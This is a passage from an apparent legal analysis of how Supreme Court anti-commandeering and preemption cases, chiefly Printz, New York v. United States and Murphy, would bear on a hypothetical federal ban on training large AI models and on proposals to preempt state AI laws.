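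The table applies these rules to five things New York might do, on the assumption that the ban gives inspectors a right to enter sites where someone is training a covered model but does not mention landlords.

| New York's action | SUNY is training the model | SUNY only owns the building |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses entry to inspectors without a warrant | Risky, though inspectors may need a warrant | Probably lawful |
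| Refuses to lend inspectors an office | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Refuses to send campus police to help | Lawful | Lawful |
| Has guards physically block inspectors who hold a warrant | Probably a crime by the guards | Probably a crime by the guards |
| Makes it a state crime to inspect without a state permit | Invalid against federal inspectors | Invalid against federal inspectors |

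Federal inspectors are still subject to some state laws. In Johnson v. Maryland (1920), the Court held that a state could not require a postal driver to get a state license, but it suggested that the driver might still have to follow ordinary rules about turning at street corners, so inspectors should obey traffic laws too. If New York charged an inspector with trespassing for carrying out an authorized search, the inspector could ask a federal court to take over the case and dismiss it. A SUNY engineer has no matching immunity from federal charges, because the Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail over state law.

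Empire AI's Beta would not fit neatly into either column, because the University at Buffalo houses the machine but a separate corporation provides it. The university could claim to be only a landlord, but if the ban also applied to anyone who hosts a large cluster, the university itself would have to let the inspectors in.

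## Why Congress may not order state officials to enforce its laws

The federal government would need many inspectors to enforce a training ban by itself. Clause C of the example bill would reduce that number by ordering state and local police to inspect suspected sites and close unlawful ones. Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1990s make that order unconstitutional, and softer wording would probably not make it constitutional.

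### The radioactive waste law

In 1979 only three sites in the country, in Nevada, Washington and South Carolina, accepted low-level radioactive waste from hospitals, laboratories and power plants. The Nevada and Washington sites closed temporarily that year. South Carolina's governor, facing the prospect of taking the whole country's waste, ordered the state's site to accept half as much.

The states worked out a plan through the National Governors' Association, and Congress put it into law in 1980. Five years later 31 states still had nowhere certain to send their waste, so Congress passed a revised bargain. The three states with sites would keep accepting waste from elsewhere until the end of 1992, and the others would use the time to make their own arrangements. Congress added three incentives:

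1. The three states could charge a fee on outside waste, which rose from $10 to $40 a cubic foot. A quarter of the fees went into a federal account, and the Energy Department paid that money to states that met a series of deadlines.
2. If a state missed the deadlines, the disposal sites could charge its waste producers several times the normal fee and eventually turn them away.
3. If a state still had no way to dispose of its waste by 1996, it had to "take title" to the waste, meaning become its owner, whenever a producer asked. A state that failed to collect the waste promptly would owe the producer damages.

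New York chose five possible sites in Allegany and Cortland counties. Residents objected, and in 1990 the state and both counties sued. In *New York v. United States* (1992), all nine Supreme Court justices upheld the first two incentives, but six struck down the third.

Justice O'Connor readily upheld the monetary incentive because Congress may tax waste shipments and offer states grants with conditions. She upheld the second incentive because it put the burden on the companies and hospitals that produced the waste. If New Yorkers did not want a disposal site, their government could decline to act, and the producers would be subject to the federal rules.

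The third incentive gave New York no such option. A state that refused to arrange for disposal had to take the waste instead. O'Connor reasoned that Congress could neither order a state to regulate waste nor hand it the waste and debts of private companies, which would amount to making the state subsidize those companies. Since each order was invalid by itself, a choice between the two was "no choice at all". New York could comply by building a site, joining with other states or letting a private firm build one, but it could not decline to comply.

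A federal training ban might include a similar choice, requiring New York either to pass its own limits on AI training or to pay for any harm done by models that private companies train in the state. That choice would be invalid because Congress could not impose either option on its own.

A New York energy official had testified for the waste law, and one of the state's senators had spoken in its favor. O'Connor held that this support made no difference. In her view, the Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states to protect individuals, so state officials cannot give that protection away. She added that officials might have selfish reasons to agree. Few people want to live near a disposal site, even though most want such sites to exist. A member of Congress can avoid blame for the location by leaving the choice to the states, and a governor can then say that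 Congress left no alternative.

Justice White, dissenting with Justices Blackmun and Stevens, thought the Court had let New York break a promise. The states had negotiated the deal among themselves, and New York had kept shipping its waste to other states under that deal. He warned that the ruling would give Congress less reason to adopt solutions the states preferred.

### The Brady Act and the sheriffs

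The waste law mainly concerned what state legislatures had to do, but clause C gives an order to police, so the closer case is the Supreme Court's *Printz v. United States* (1997).

The Brady Act of 1993 required the federal government to set up a national system for instant background checks on gun buyers by November 1998. Until the system was ready, Congress relied on the chief law enforcement officer where the buyer lived, usually a sheriff or police chief. A gun dealer had to send that officer a form with the buyer's details and, in most cases, wait five business days. During that time the officer had to "make a reasonable effort" to find out whether the sale would be illegal, which included searching state, local and national records.

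The Act required little beyond the search. An officer who found that the buyer was a felon did not have to stop the sale or even tell the dealer. If the officer did tell the dealer, the buyer could ask for written reasons. If the search turned up nothing, the officer had to destroy the form.

Jay Printz, the sheriff of Ravalli County, Montana, and Richard Mack, the sheriff of Graham County, Arizona, sued separately. The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. Justice Scalia conceded that no constitutional text addressed the precise question, so he looked to history, the Constitution's structure and the Court's earlier decisions.

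Scalia found almost no federal statutes before the late twentieth century that gave orders to state executive officers. In 1789 the First Congress needed somewhere to hold federal prisoners. It recommended that state legislatures pass laws telling their jailers to take them, rather than ordering the jailers itself, and offered 50 cents a month for each prisoner. When Georgia refused, Congress let the federal marshal rent a temporary jail. In 1917 Congress authorized President Woodrow Wilson to use state officers to run the military draft, but Wilson asked the governors for help, and each consented. Scalia inferred that earlier Congresses probably didn't believe they had the power to command state officers, because it was so useful that they would otherwise have used it. He admitted that this evidence was not conclusive.

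Scalia's structural argument began with the Articles of Confederation, under which Congress mostly had to act through the states. That had worked badly, so the framers gave Congress the power to make laws for people directly. Scalia also argued that commandeering would weaken the president. The Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out federal law, but the Brady Act gave part of that job to thousands of local officers whom the president could not appoint or fire.

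The government's supporters relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for using its other powers. Scalia answered that a law violating state sovereignty is not "proper". Justice Stevens called this circular, since the Court still had to decide whether the Constitution gives states that kind of sovereignty. His criticism seems fair, so Scalia's argument adds little to the history and structure on which it depends.

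Scalia thought precedent was his most conclusive ground. In 1992 the Court had said that Congress may not compel states to "enact or administer" a federal regulatory program, and checking gun buyers was plainly administering one. In two decisions from the early 1980s, Hodel and FERC v. Mississippi, the Court had upheld federal programs only after finding that they did not force states to take part. Stevens replied that the Court did not have to follow the words "or administer", because the 1992 case concerned legislation and could be decided without them. He may have been right in 1997, but his objection does not apply to clause C, because Printz turned the remark into a holding.

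### Cost, blame and the refusal to weigh them

One reason the two decisions give for the rule is that voters need to know whom to blame. If Congress regulates people directly, it answers for the results. But if it orders a state to regulate them, O'Connor wrote, state officials may take the criticism while the members of Congress who designed the program escape it. Scalia applied this reasoning to the Brady Act. Gun buyers would have to wait for the sheriff, and would probably blame the sheriff even for an error in a federal database.

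Stevens had more confidence in voters. He expected sheriffs to tell disappointed buyers which government had passed the law, and noted that Mack had published a book about his views on guns. A national ban on training AI would be at least as well known as the Brady Act, so few New Yorkers would think it came from the state police. They might still blame the police for how they enforced it. For example, if troopers shut down a data center and a hospital's records went offline, the hospital would call state officials in Albany first.

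The argument about cost is stronger. Scalia objected that members of Congress could take credit for solving a problem without raising federal taxes to pay for the solution. Stevens answered that Congress had already dealt with this in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, which lets a member object to a bill that would impose more than $50 million in unfunded costs on states. Congress must then decide explicitly whether to go ahead, but it can still do so. Clause C would also be expensive to obey, because few police departments employ anyone who can inspect a room full of servers and work out how many operations a training run has used.

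Scalia's broadest reason was the division of power. He wrote that the federal government would become immeasurably stronger if it could use the police of all 50 states at no cost to itself. If it has to hire its own agents, it can enforce only as much law as it is willing to pay for. Stevens predicted that the rule would backfire because Congress would build large federal bureaucracies in response. He doubted that a national police force was safer for liberty than giving local sheriffs a few duties.

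Immigration enforcement has since given each of them some support. Just Security's *Commandeering, Coercion, and Executive Power*, a 2026 essay, reports that states generally won when the first Trump administration tried to make them cooperate with immigration officers. The second Trump administration has sharply enlarged its immigration force and moved other federal agents to the same work, and the rule against commandeering does not stop federal agents from acting on their own. These events suggest that a determined government can hire and reassign enough agents to work around states that refuse to help, but they do not prove Stevens right, because the administration may have wanted a bigger force anyway. A government that wanted to enforce a training ban could do the same.

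Federal lawyers argued in Printz that the background checks served an important purpose, would be required for only a few years and took little time. Scalia refused to weigh these points, though he allowed that they might matter if a law covered everyone and happened to burden states. Because the whole purpose of this part of the Brady Act was to direct state officers, he held that "no comparative assessment of the various interests" could cure the defect. O'Connor had been just as firm about the waste law, writing that the Constitution "protects us from our own best intentions", although she accepted that the shortage of disposal sites was a pressing national problem.

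Supporters of a training ban would present evidence that one illegal run could cause a catastrophe and that a raid would take the police only an afternoon. Under Printz, a court could believe all of this evidence and still have to strike down clause C.

### What the dissenters argued

Stevens wrote the main dissent, which Justices Souter, Ginsburg and Breyer joined. He began with the Constitution's text, arguing that Congress may regulate commerce in handguns and pass laws necessary and proper for that purpose, and that Article VI requires state officers to swear to support the Constitution, under which federal law is supreme. He found no sentence in it that lets a local police officer ignore a valid federal statute.

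He also disputed Scalia's account of the early statutes. In 1790 Congress required state courts to consider applications for citizenship and their clerks to record them. A 1798 law fined clerks who failed to send in reports, and in 1802 Congress gave clerks the job of registering foreigners who wanted to become citizens. Another 1790 law dealt with crews who thought their ship was unsafe. If no federal judge was nearby, a state judge had to appoint three people with maritime experience to examine the ship, and then decide whether it could sail.

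Scalia answered that all of these duties fell on courts. The Supremacy Clause expressly binds state judges, and judges had always applied the laws of other governments. He also suspected that the citizenship duties applied only in states that had chosen to let their courts handle citizenship. Stevens thought Scalia was relying on job titles. Judges in the 1790s did much of what executive officers do now, including laying out city streets, so a judge could well be ordered to do executive work.

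The ship law is the closest example to clause C, since both involve sending people to inspect something dangerous and stop it from operating. Scalia is more convincing about this law, because the judge ruled after receiving a report, much as a modern judge might after hearing from an expert. Stevens is more convincing about the clerks, because Congress ordered state employees to keep a register, which is ordinary administrative work.

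Stevens also worried that in an emergency the country might need air raid wardens, mass vaccination or a response to a terrorist threat before federal staff could arrive. He saw nothing in the Constitution to stop Congress from enlisting state officers in the meantime. He pointed out that Congress regarded gun violence as such an emergency, and that Brady Act checks had blocked about 6,600 sales a month between 1994 and 1996. Similarly, if a company in Buffalo began a dangerous AI training run overnight, city police could be there long before anyone from Washington. The majority recognized no exception for emergencies, though the case did not involve a true one.

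Justice Souter found the case closer than he had expected. His position ultimately rested on The Federalist, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote to win support for the Constitution. In No. 27, Hamilton wrote that state legislatures, courts and magistrates would become part of the national government's operations and "auxiliary to the enforcement of its laws". Souter took this to mean that Congress could require state officers to help enforce federal law.

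Scalia objected to Souter's reading of Hamilton on two grounds. Hamilton said that state officers' oath would make them "auxiliary" to law enforcement without any order from Congress, so he might have meant only that they must not obstruct federal law. Hamilton also named legislatures first, although Souter himself agreed that Congress cannot order a legislature to pass laws. Souter answered the first objection by saying that "auxiliary" poorly describes people who merely stay out of the way. He answered the second by saying that an executive officer's job is to carry out the law as written, while a legislator's is to decide what the law should be, so only the executive officer can take orders without giving up the job. Souter's reading is the more natural one, but his argument relies heavily on a single sentence of Hamilton's. He was also less favorable to Congress than Stevens was, since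 he thought it might have to pay states fair value for the work.

Justice Breyer pointed out that in Switzerland, Germany and the European Union, the central authority makes many laws that the member states then carry out. People there believe that this protects local control better than a large central bureaucracy would. Scalia replied that foreign examples help people write a constitution, not interpret one, and that the framers had studied similar federations and rejected them. His reply may be sufficient on what the American Constitution means, but it does not address Breyer's practical point that federations can assign work to their members for decades without absorbing them.

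### Whether the founders accepted commandeering

The main scholarly attack on Printz concerns its history. Campbell (2013), in *Commandeering and Constitutional Change*, argues that Scalia's opinion reversed the positions of the founding era. Scalia treated Hamilton's support for using state officers as the position of an extreme nationalist, but Campbell argues that it was a concession to defenders of the states. They had recently rejected a national tax on imports because Hamilton and others insisted that federal officers, not state ones, collect it. The Federalists, who supported the new Constitution, later answered this objection by saying that the national government would use state officers.

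According to Jotwell, a website where law professors review new scholarship, the article's central insight is that the usual sides were reversed at the founding. The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution and feared for the states, favored commandeering. Their position is understandable, since a farmer in 1788 might well have preferred to pay a federal tax to a neighbor who worked for the state rather than to a stranger sent by Congress.

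Saikrishna Prakash had doubted the history before Campbell did. His 1993 article, which Scalia quoted on a different point, concluded that the original Constitution let Congress commandeer state executives but not state legislatures.

Scalia partly answered this in his opinion. Hamilton and Madison both predicted that state officers would collect federal taxes, but a prediction that states will help does not show that Congress can make them. Scalia thought both men assumed that the states would agree. O'Connor had found related evidence in the records of the Constitutional Convention. An early draft of the New Jersey Plan, one of the two main proposals there, would have had state judges and executive officers carry out federal laws. The delegates apparently never debated this, and they rejected the plan. The rejection is weak evidence, since they had many other reasons for it.

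Campbell's claim is harder to answer than Souter's reading of No. 27 because it concerns a strong consensus that commandeering was constitutional, not just the meaning of one essay. But part of the article also helps defenders of Printz, because it explains that early Congresses generally avoided using state officers and that this habit, together with changing political priorities, quickly eroded the consensus. A judge who believes that long practice can settle an unclear text could accept all of this and still side with the sheriffs, though that would be much harder for a judge who cares only about what people understood in 1788.

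The historical criticism would probably not help the government defend clause C. Scalia's arguments from structure and precedent do not depend on what Hamilton meant, and states today go to court to avoid federal orders, whatever the states' defenders wanted in the 1780s. In 2018, the Court extended the Printz rule in Murphy. A lower court would have to apply Printz even if it thought Campbell was right.

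### Raids, chip inspections and "reasonable efforts"

If a company were training a model above the limit at a private data center outside Albany and federal officials invoked clause C, the New York State Police could refuse to go. The Court refused to let Congress require even a search of records, and entering a building to shut down its machines is a far greater demand. Clause B's fines and prison terms would not change this, because nobody can lawfully punish a trooper for disobeying an invalid order. A federal AI department could not issue the same order by regulation. Federal agents could carry out the raid themselves.

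Under Scalia's reasoning in the Brady Act case, a drafter could not save clause C by addressing it to "each police officer" instead of to New York. Stevens had defended the Act on the ground that it gave duties to individual officers and not to states. Scalia replied that an order to people in their official capacity is an order to the government they work for, and that Congress could not control all of a state's officers while claiming to leave the state alone.

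Extending the duty to private security guards would not work either. Under Garcia and Reno v. Condon, Congress can often bind a state by giving private parties the same duty. Stevens argued that a problem so easily avoided cannot be very serious. Scalia answered that no private person could have had the same duty as the sheriffs, who had to search records that only officials could see. A raid is an even clearer case, because a private guard has no authority to enter another company's building and close it.

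The result is partly different if SUNY is doing the training, because Clause A then requires SUNY to stop and a federal court can order its officials to comply. O'Connor explained that such court orders are not commandeering, because the Constitution gives federal courts the power to enforce federal law against state officials but does not give Congress the power to command them. Congress still could not require the state police to shut down the machine.

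A more modest bill might require state building inspectors to count the chips in each data center. Federal lawyers would argue that this involves no judgment, since an inspector only reads labels and records a number. They made much the same argument in Printz, claiming that Congress may demand limited help that does not require local officers to make policy. Scalia doubted that a lack of discretion made matters any better. He quoted a 1975 appeals court opinion about reducing states to "puppets of a ventriloquist Congress" and suggested that states are arguably less independent when Congress leaves their officials no decisions than when it lets them make some.

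An order that state officials inspect chips would therefore fail, at least when the chips belong to someone other than the state. But a law requiring every owner of a large cluster to count its own chips would also apply to SUNY. If a state agency already had the counts on file, a federal demand for a copy would raise a question that Printz left open, which is whether Congress may require states to provide information.

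The weakest version of clause C would require the sheriff of Erie County, which includes Buffalo, to make only "reasonable efforts" to find illegal training runs. Breyer thought that this phrase in the Brady Act protected local officers, because what is reasonable depends on their time and money. Scalia saw it as proof that they were making policy. One sheriff might limit each check to half an hour and never take a detective off a serious case, while another might do much more, and both would be obeying the law. Choosing between those approaches means setting priorities for local police. The Erie County sheriff would likewise have to choose between looking for GPUs and investigating burglaries.

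Congress could not order local police to enforce the ban even temporarily, until the new department in the Sanders–Casar bill is ready. The Brady Act used sheriffs this way while the federal government built its own system, and the Supreme Court struck that requirement down. Paying the sheriffs would not be enough by itself, because Scalia objected to the blame they would bear as well as the cost. Congress would need the sheriffs to agree, and in some states they would not be free to do so.

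### Cities, counties and officers who want to help

Clause C covers local police as well as state troopers, and the rule protects both. Stevens thought it inconsistent to protect local officers, since the Court had always refused to give cities and counties the states' sovereign immunity. Scalia answered that the difference between states and local governments matters only for immunity. He expressly concluded that Congress may not command the officers of a state's "political subdivisions".

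Minneapolis relied on the same principle in early 2026. Mayor Jacob Frey said that the city does not and will not enforce federal immigration law, and President Trump called this a very serious violation of the law. Root (2026) pointed out in *Trump vs. Scalia on Sanctuary Cities and the Minneapolis Immigration Crackdown* that Scalia's opinion supports the mayor. Although the politics have changed since 1997, when the rule helped two sheriffs who opposed gun control, a city police department's legal position is the same. Buffalo's police could refuse to look for illegal training runs on the same basis.

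The rule protects a city only from the federal government. New York's Legislature could order Buffalo's police to help enforce a training ban, because cities get their powers from the state.

The Legislature could also forbid state officials to help enforce the ban. Some sheriffs might be glad to help close an unlawful data center, and O'Connor noted in Printz that officers remained free to carry out background checks voluntarily, but the state decides whether its officers may volunteer. Printz himself could not have done so, since Montana law barred counties from regulating handgun sales. Just Security explains that a state can act only through its officials, so its right to refuse help would mean little if it could not forbid them to give it. The Ninth Circuit accepted that states have this power when it rejected a federal challenge to the California Values Act, which limits how far state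 and local police may assist immigration officers.

If New York passed a similar law for AI and Albany County's sheriff still sent deputies on a federal raid, the state could discipline the sheriff, even if federal officials had invited the deputies to take part. An executive order from early in Trump's second term suggested that state police should follow the president's instructions over state law, but the president has no power to exempt them from state law. Congress would also have trouble doing so, because a federal statute forbidding New York to restrict its own officers would limit what the state may enact, and the Court treated that as commandeering in Murphy.

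## Why Congress may override state laws but not dictate them

Clause D of the example bill forbids states to license or authorize training that the Act prohibits. Congress used the same two verbs in a sports betting law that the Supreme Court struck down in 2018. Clause D is valid only if a court can read it as a rule about private developers and not as an order to state legislatures. This is true even though clause D looks milder than the order to the police in clause C, since a state could obey it by doing nothing.

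### New Jersey's repeal of its betting ban

Congress passed the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act in 1992 to stop sports betting from spreading. The Act made it unlawful for a state to "sponsor, operate, advertise, promote, license, or authorize" such betting. A separate provision applied to private operators only when they acted under a state's law. Congress let the Justice Department and sports organizations sue to stop violations, but it did not make sports betting a federal crime. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Act to cost the federal government nothing. Nevada and three other states could keep the betting they already allowed, and New Jersey had a year to legalize betting in Atlantic City.

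New Jersey let the year pass but legalized sports betting two decades later, in 2012. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs college sports, sued along with several professional leagues. A federal appeals court ruled for them, reasoning that the Act did not make states "lift a finger" and that New Jersey could still repeal its old ban. The Justice Department made the same point when it urged the Supreme Court not to hear the case. So in 2014 the legislature repealed the ban for bettors aged 21 or over at racetracks and Atlantic City casinos. The leagues sued again and won, because the appeals court decided that such a selective repeal amounted to authorizing the betting.

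In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with New Jersey. Justice Alito first considered what the Act meant by "authorize". He reasoned that a state authorizes betting when it lifts a ban, because people who could not run a betting business before now have the state's permission. Nobody says that a state authorizes its residents to eat apples, because no law ever stopped them. On that reading, the Act made New Jersey keep criminal laws it no longer wanted, and the Justice Department conceded that Congress could not do that. Alito thought the Act would fail on a narrower reading too, since Congress would still be telling a legislature which laws it could pass.

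The leagues answered that the radioactive waste law and the Brady Act had required states to act, while the betting law only prohibited certain actions. Alito called this distinction "empty". He imagined Congress ordering states with legal betting to outlaw it and the rest to keep their bans, and saw no good reason to think the first order more intrusive than the second. Either way, Congress would decide the content of a state's criminal law.

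The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose that in 2027 New York made it a crime to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, and Congress then prohibited states from authorizing such training. If New Yorkers later elected a legislature that wanted to repeal the law, it could not do so, and New York would have to keep a criminal law that only Congress wanted.

### The Court's test for preemption

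The leagues also argued that the Act simply preempted New Jersey's law. The Supreme Court replied that a federal provision preempts state law only if it meets two requirements:

1. It rests on a power that the Constitution gives Congress. The Supremacy Clause is not such a power.
2. It is best read as regulating private actors, not states.

A federal law can regulate private actors by restricting them or by giving them rights. One of Alito's examples was a federal rule that barred makers of generic drugs from changing their federally approved labels. State injury law effectively required one maker to add a warning, and the federal rule prevailed. The betting provision did not restrict private actors or give them a right to take bets. A company could have opened a betting business without violating the provision, with or without the state's permission.

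Two simplified versions of clause D show how the test works:

- (D1) No state may authorize anyone to train an AI model above the threshold.
- (D2) No person may train an AI model above the threshold, whatever state law provides.

Both versions concern private training, which this analysis assumes Congress can ban. D1 still fails because only a state can violate it, while D2 passes because it applies directly to the developer. The table compares them as if each were the only federal law on the subject.

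| Event | Under D1 | Under D2 |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains above the threshold in a state with no AI law | Nobody violates D1 | The company violates federal law |
| New York gives the company a permit | New York violates D1 | The permit is no defense to a federal charge |
| New York repeals its own training ban | New York violates D1 | The repeal is valid, but the federal ban still applies |
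| The company trains while New York's own ban is in force | Only New York can prosecute | The Justice Department can prosecute, and perhaps New York too |

As long as New York had a ban of its own, a company there would face much the same risk under either version.

The actual clause D falls between the two. It covers only training "that this Act forbids", and clause A already bans everyone from that training. A court could therefore read clause D as a reminder that a state license is no defense, and courts prefer a reasonable reading that keeps a statute constitutional. But clause B punishes "violators". If the Justice Department sued New York for passing a permit law, it would be treating clause D as an order to the Legislature, and Alito wrote that Congress may not order a legislature to refrain from licensing. A drafter would lose nothing by deleting clause D and adding to clause A that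 no state license or authorization is a defense.

### Whether the distinction is only one of wording

If Congress can fix D1 by changing the subject of the sentence, the rule may seem to be a test of drafting skill. Alito's discussion of airlines strengthens this objection. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it provided that no state "shall enact or enforce any law" relating to their rates, routes or services. That sounds like an order not to legislate, yet Alito treated it as ordinary preemption. He warned against being "confused by the way in which a preemption provision is phrased" and explained that the provision gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal limits.

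The best reply is that the airline law gave private parties a right, while the betting provision gave them neither rights nor duties. An airline can tell a court that federal law entitles it to ignore a state fare rule. D1 has the same defect as the betting provision, and a court could not repair it by reading a ban on developers into it, because the Supreme Court held in 1812 that federal courts cannot create crimes. A court can often save an order that states not *restrict* something by treating it as a right for the people who benefit, but it can't do the same for an order that states not *permit* something.

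The difference also affects who pays for the policy and who takes the blame. In *Moratoria After Murphy*, an essay on a Yale law journal's blog, Riggs contrasts the betting law with the federal marijuana ban, which punishes possession directly and does not require states to punish it. If orders like D1 were valid, Congress could have stopped states from legalizing marijuana and left most of the enforcement to state police.

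The objection is stronger for AI training than for marijuana. Few data centers could carry out a training run of 10^26 operations, so federal agents might be able to enforce the ban without state help, and developers might hardly notice which version Congress had chosen. The choice would still matter to New York, because under D1 it could not change its own law.

### What fell with the order to New Jersey

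The betting law also barred states from running sports lotteries themselves. The Supreme Court did not decide whether that part was unconstitutional on its own. Six justices struck it down because they thought Congress would not have wanted it without the ban on states authorizing private betting. In 1992, people saw state lotteries, where tickets cost a few dollars, as more benign than casinos, where gamblers could lose heavily and organized crime might get involved. Alito wrote that letting private casinos take bets while forbidding state lotteries would have seemed "exactly backwards" to that Congress. He added that barring states from a business open to private companies would be unusual and that it was unclear what might justify it. States could quote that remark if Congress banned only state-run AI training.

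The Court also struck down the provision on private operators. By itself, it would have prohibited betting only in states that had chosen to allow it, a policy Alito called "perverse". Enforcing it against many operators would also have cost money that Congress had not expected to spend.

Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, accused the majority of using an ax where a scalpel would do. In the radioactive waste and Brady Act cases, the Court had removed only the offending provisions. Her strongest point was that Alito struck down the lottery provision by assuming that private casinos could take bets, which they could do only if he also struck down the provision on private operators. Keeping both provisions would have stopped both states and casinos from running sports betting, as Congress wanted. Justice Breyer, who agreed with Alito about commandeering, joined this part of the dissent and suggested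 that Congress might have meant the private provision as a backup. Alito's evidence about cost is a partial answer, but Ginsburg's reading seems closer to the purpose of the Act.

A badly designed AI bill could fail in the same way. Suppose Congress barred states from training large models and from authorizing anyone else to train them, but did not ban private training directly. A court would strike down the ban on authorizing. The remaining law would bar SUNY, but not OpenAI, from training large models. A court following Murphy could well conclude that Congress would not have wanted such a law, and strike down the ban on state-run training as well.

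The example bill avoids this because clause A covers states and companies in the same sentence. If a court struck down clause D, the ban would work as before. A seventh clause could add protection by stating that the ban survives if other clauses are struck down. Justice Thomas, who joined Alito's opinion, complained that without such a clause, judges have to guess what Congress wanted. In Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants (2020), Justice Brett Kavanaugh's lead opinion said that courts should follow such a clause except in extraordinary circumstances.

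### Proposals to stop states from regulating AI

The current argument about Murphy and AI concerns federal laws that would stop states from *restricting* AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and considered a five-year version, then voted 99–1 to remove it, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposes the idea. Republicans were promoting similar language again by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

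In *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2025) argued that the House moratorium was not preemption, because Congress had not adopted substantive AI rules for state laws to conflict with. Goodman thought the moratorium simply told states to stop regulating, which Murphy probably forbade. Goodman also doubted that Congress had power over everything the moratorium covered, such as a Tennessee law on AI products that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools. Supporters compared the moratorium to a 1998 law that barred states from taxing internet transactions for three years. Goodman replied that the tax law was far narrower and shorter, and that some scholars think even a law like that would be invalid after Murphy.

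Riggs thinks that broad preemption without any federal standard would be unwise but constitutional. Under the airline case, the objection to the wording fails. As for the lack of federal rules, Murphy allows preemption by a law that only gives private people a right, and Congress can create a right without setting up a regulatory program. The Civil Rights Act of 1866, for example, gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts but did not regulate how they made them. Riggs adds that adding federal rules would not make commandeering constitutional. Congress regulated gun sales heavily in the 1990s, and its order to the sheriffs was still invalid.

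It is harder to say what right a moratorium would give anyone. Riggs imagines that California forbids students to use AI to write essays, Congress then freezes new state AI laws, and the freeze blocks Montana from adopting the same rule. Students in Montana could use AI to write essays and students in California could not, so Congress would not have given all Americans a right to do any particular thing. Riggs answers that they would all have a right not to be subject to one kind of law, state AI laws passed after the freeze. Airlines have a similar right. They are exempt from state laws about fares but not from state laws against prostitution, though those also limit the services an airline can sell. The House text would have suspended both old and new state AI laws, so it would not have created this difference between states.

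Riggs has the better argument about state laws that restrict private companies. Alito himself described federal immigration law as giving people a right to be free of any additional registration rules, although in that case Congress had adopted a full set of its own. Murphy would still limit Congress under Riggs's theory, since Congress could not order a state to pass a ban or to keep one.

But the theory does not cover everything in the House text. Goodman mentions a Texas bill that would have required state agencies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. Such a law governs Texas's own offices. Blocking it would give a private company no obvious right, so the federal ban looks much more like an order to Texas about how to run its government.

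The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would be easier to defend. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors, with fines of up to $1 million a day. For three years, states could not use laws specifically aimed at AI model development. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that a state could neither pass such laws nor enforce existing ones, but could still apply its general laws, common law and rules on how people use AI. This resembles the airline law because developers would be free to build models subject to federal limits.

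Two parts of the draft could still cause legal problems. Smaller developers would escape state rules on development without taking on the main federal duties, so a court might have to decide whether to accept Riggs's view of rights without rules. The ban on state laws might also seem to cover a New York statute limiting what SUNY itself may train, though a court would probably read the ban more narrowly. In Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League (2004), the Supreme Court considered a federal statute that barred states from prohibiting "any entity" from offering telecommunications services. It held that Missouri could still forbid its own cities to offer them because Congress had not clearly said otherwise.

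None of these proposals has become law. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that preemption would need support from both parties, but the draft drew immediate criticism. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and a House Democratic commission said it did not meet "the enormity of the moment". In July the sponsors' work produced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Trahan had revised the bill by early December, and the new version would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

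President Trump's executive order of December 2025 also aimed at a single national policy, partly by threatening states' funding. The privacy group EPIC, which has opposed each federal attempt since then, maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right about a president acting alone. An agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only if Congress has authorized it to.

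### What a state may still do under a training ban

If Congress enacted clause A, states could still repeal their own AI restrictions. California could repeal SB 53, and a state with its own training ban could repeal all or part of it, as New Jersey did with part of its sports betting ban. For example, the state could exempt public universities and keep the ban for companies. Those universities would no longer face state penalties, but clause A would still bind them.

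A state could also decline to copy the federal rule. If New York had no law against large training runs, Congress could not make it pass one, and the state police would have no state crime to investigate. The Legislature could pass a resolution condemning the ban. Alito noted that the Court has never let the federal government stop a legislature from expressing its views.

These freedoms would matter less for AI than they did for betting. New Jersey's repeal led to legal sports betting because Congress had never banned the betting itself. If New York repealed a training ban while clause A was in force, a company that carried out a large training run would still be committing a federal crime, and federal rather than state prosecutors would handle the case.

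## Demands for information, records and registration

Clause E of the example bill requires owners of large computing clusters to register them with the federal government, and it requires state utility regulators to report large power loads. The registration requirement is almost certainly valid even when the owner is a state. The reporting requirement is harder to judge because the Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can make a state's executive officials hand over information.

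### The question that Printz left open

In Printz, federal lawyers defended the Brady Act by pointing to other recent statutes that gave duties to state officials. Justice Scalia set some of these aside because they required "only the provision of information to the Federal Government", while the sheriffs' case was about forcing state officers to help run a federal program. Justice O'Connor, who joined his opinion, wrote separately that the Court was right not to decide whether "purely ministerial reporting requirements" are also invalid. Her example was a law requiring state and local police to report missing children to the Justice Department.

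Federal lawyers can therefore say that Printz does not forbid a reporting duty. But states can quote a footnote in Printz where Scalia objected that the Brady Act made sheriffs provide "information that belongs to the State". In 2025, Judge D'Agostino relied on that footnote in one of the New York immigration cases when describing what the Court had struck down.

The footnote is weaker evidence than it looks. Scalia was explaining why Congress could not have given private citizens the same duty as the sheriffs, and that duty required the sheriffs to investigate before they had anything to report. He did not address the case where Congress asks only for a copy of a file that officials already have.

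### What Brackeen decided about shared duties and court records

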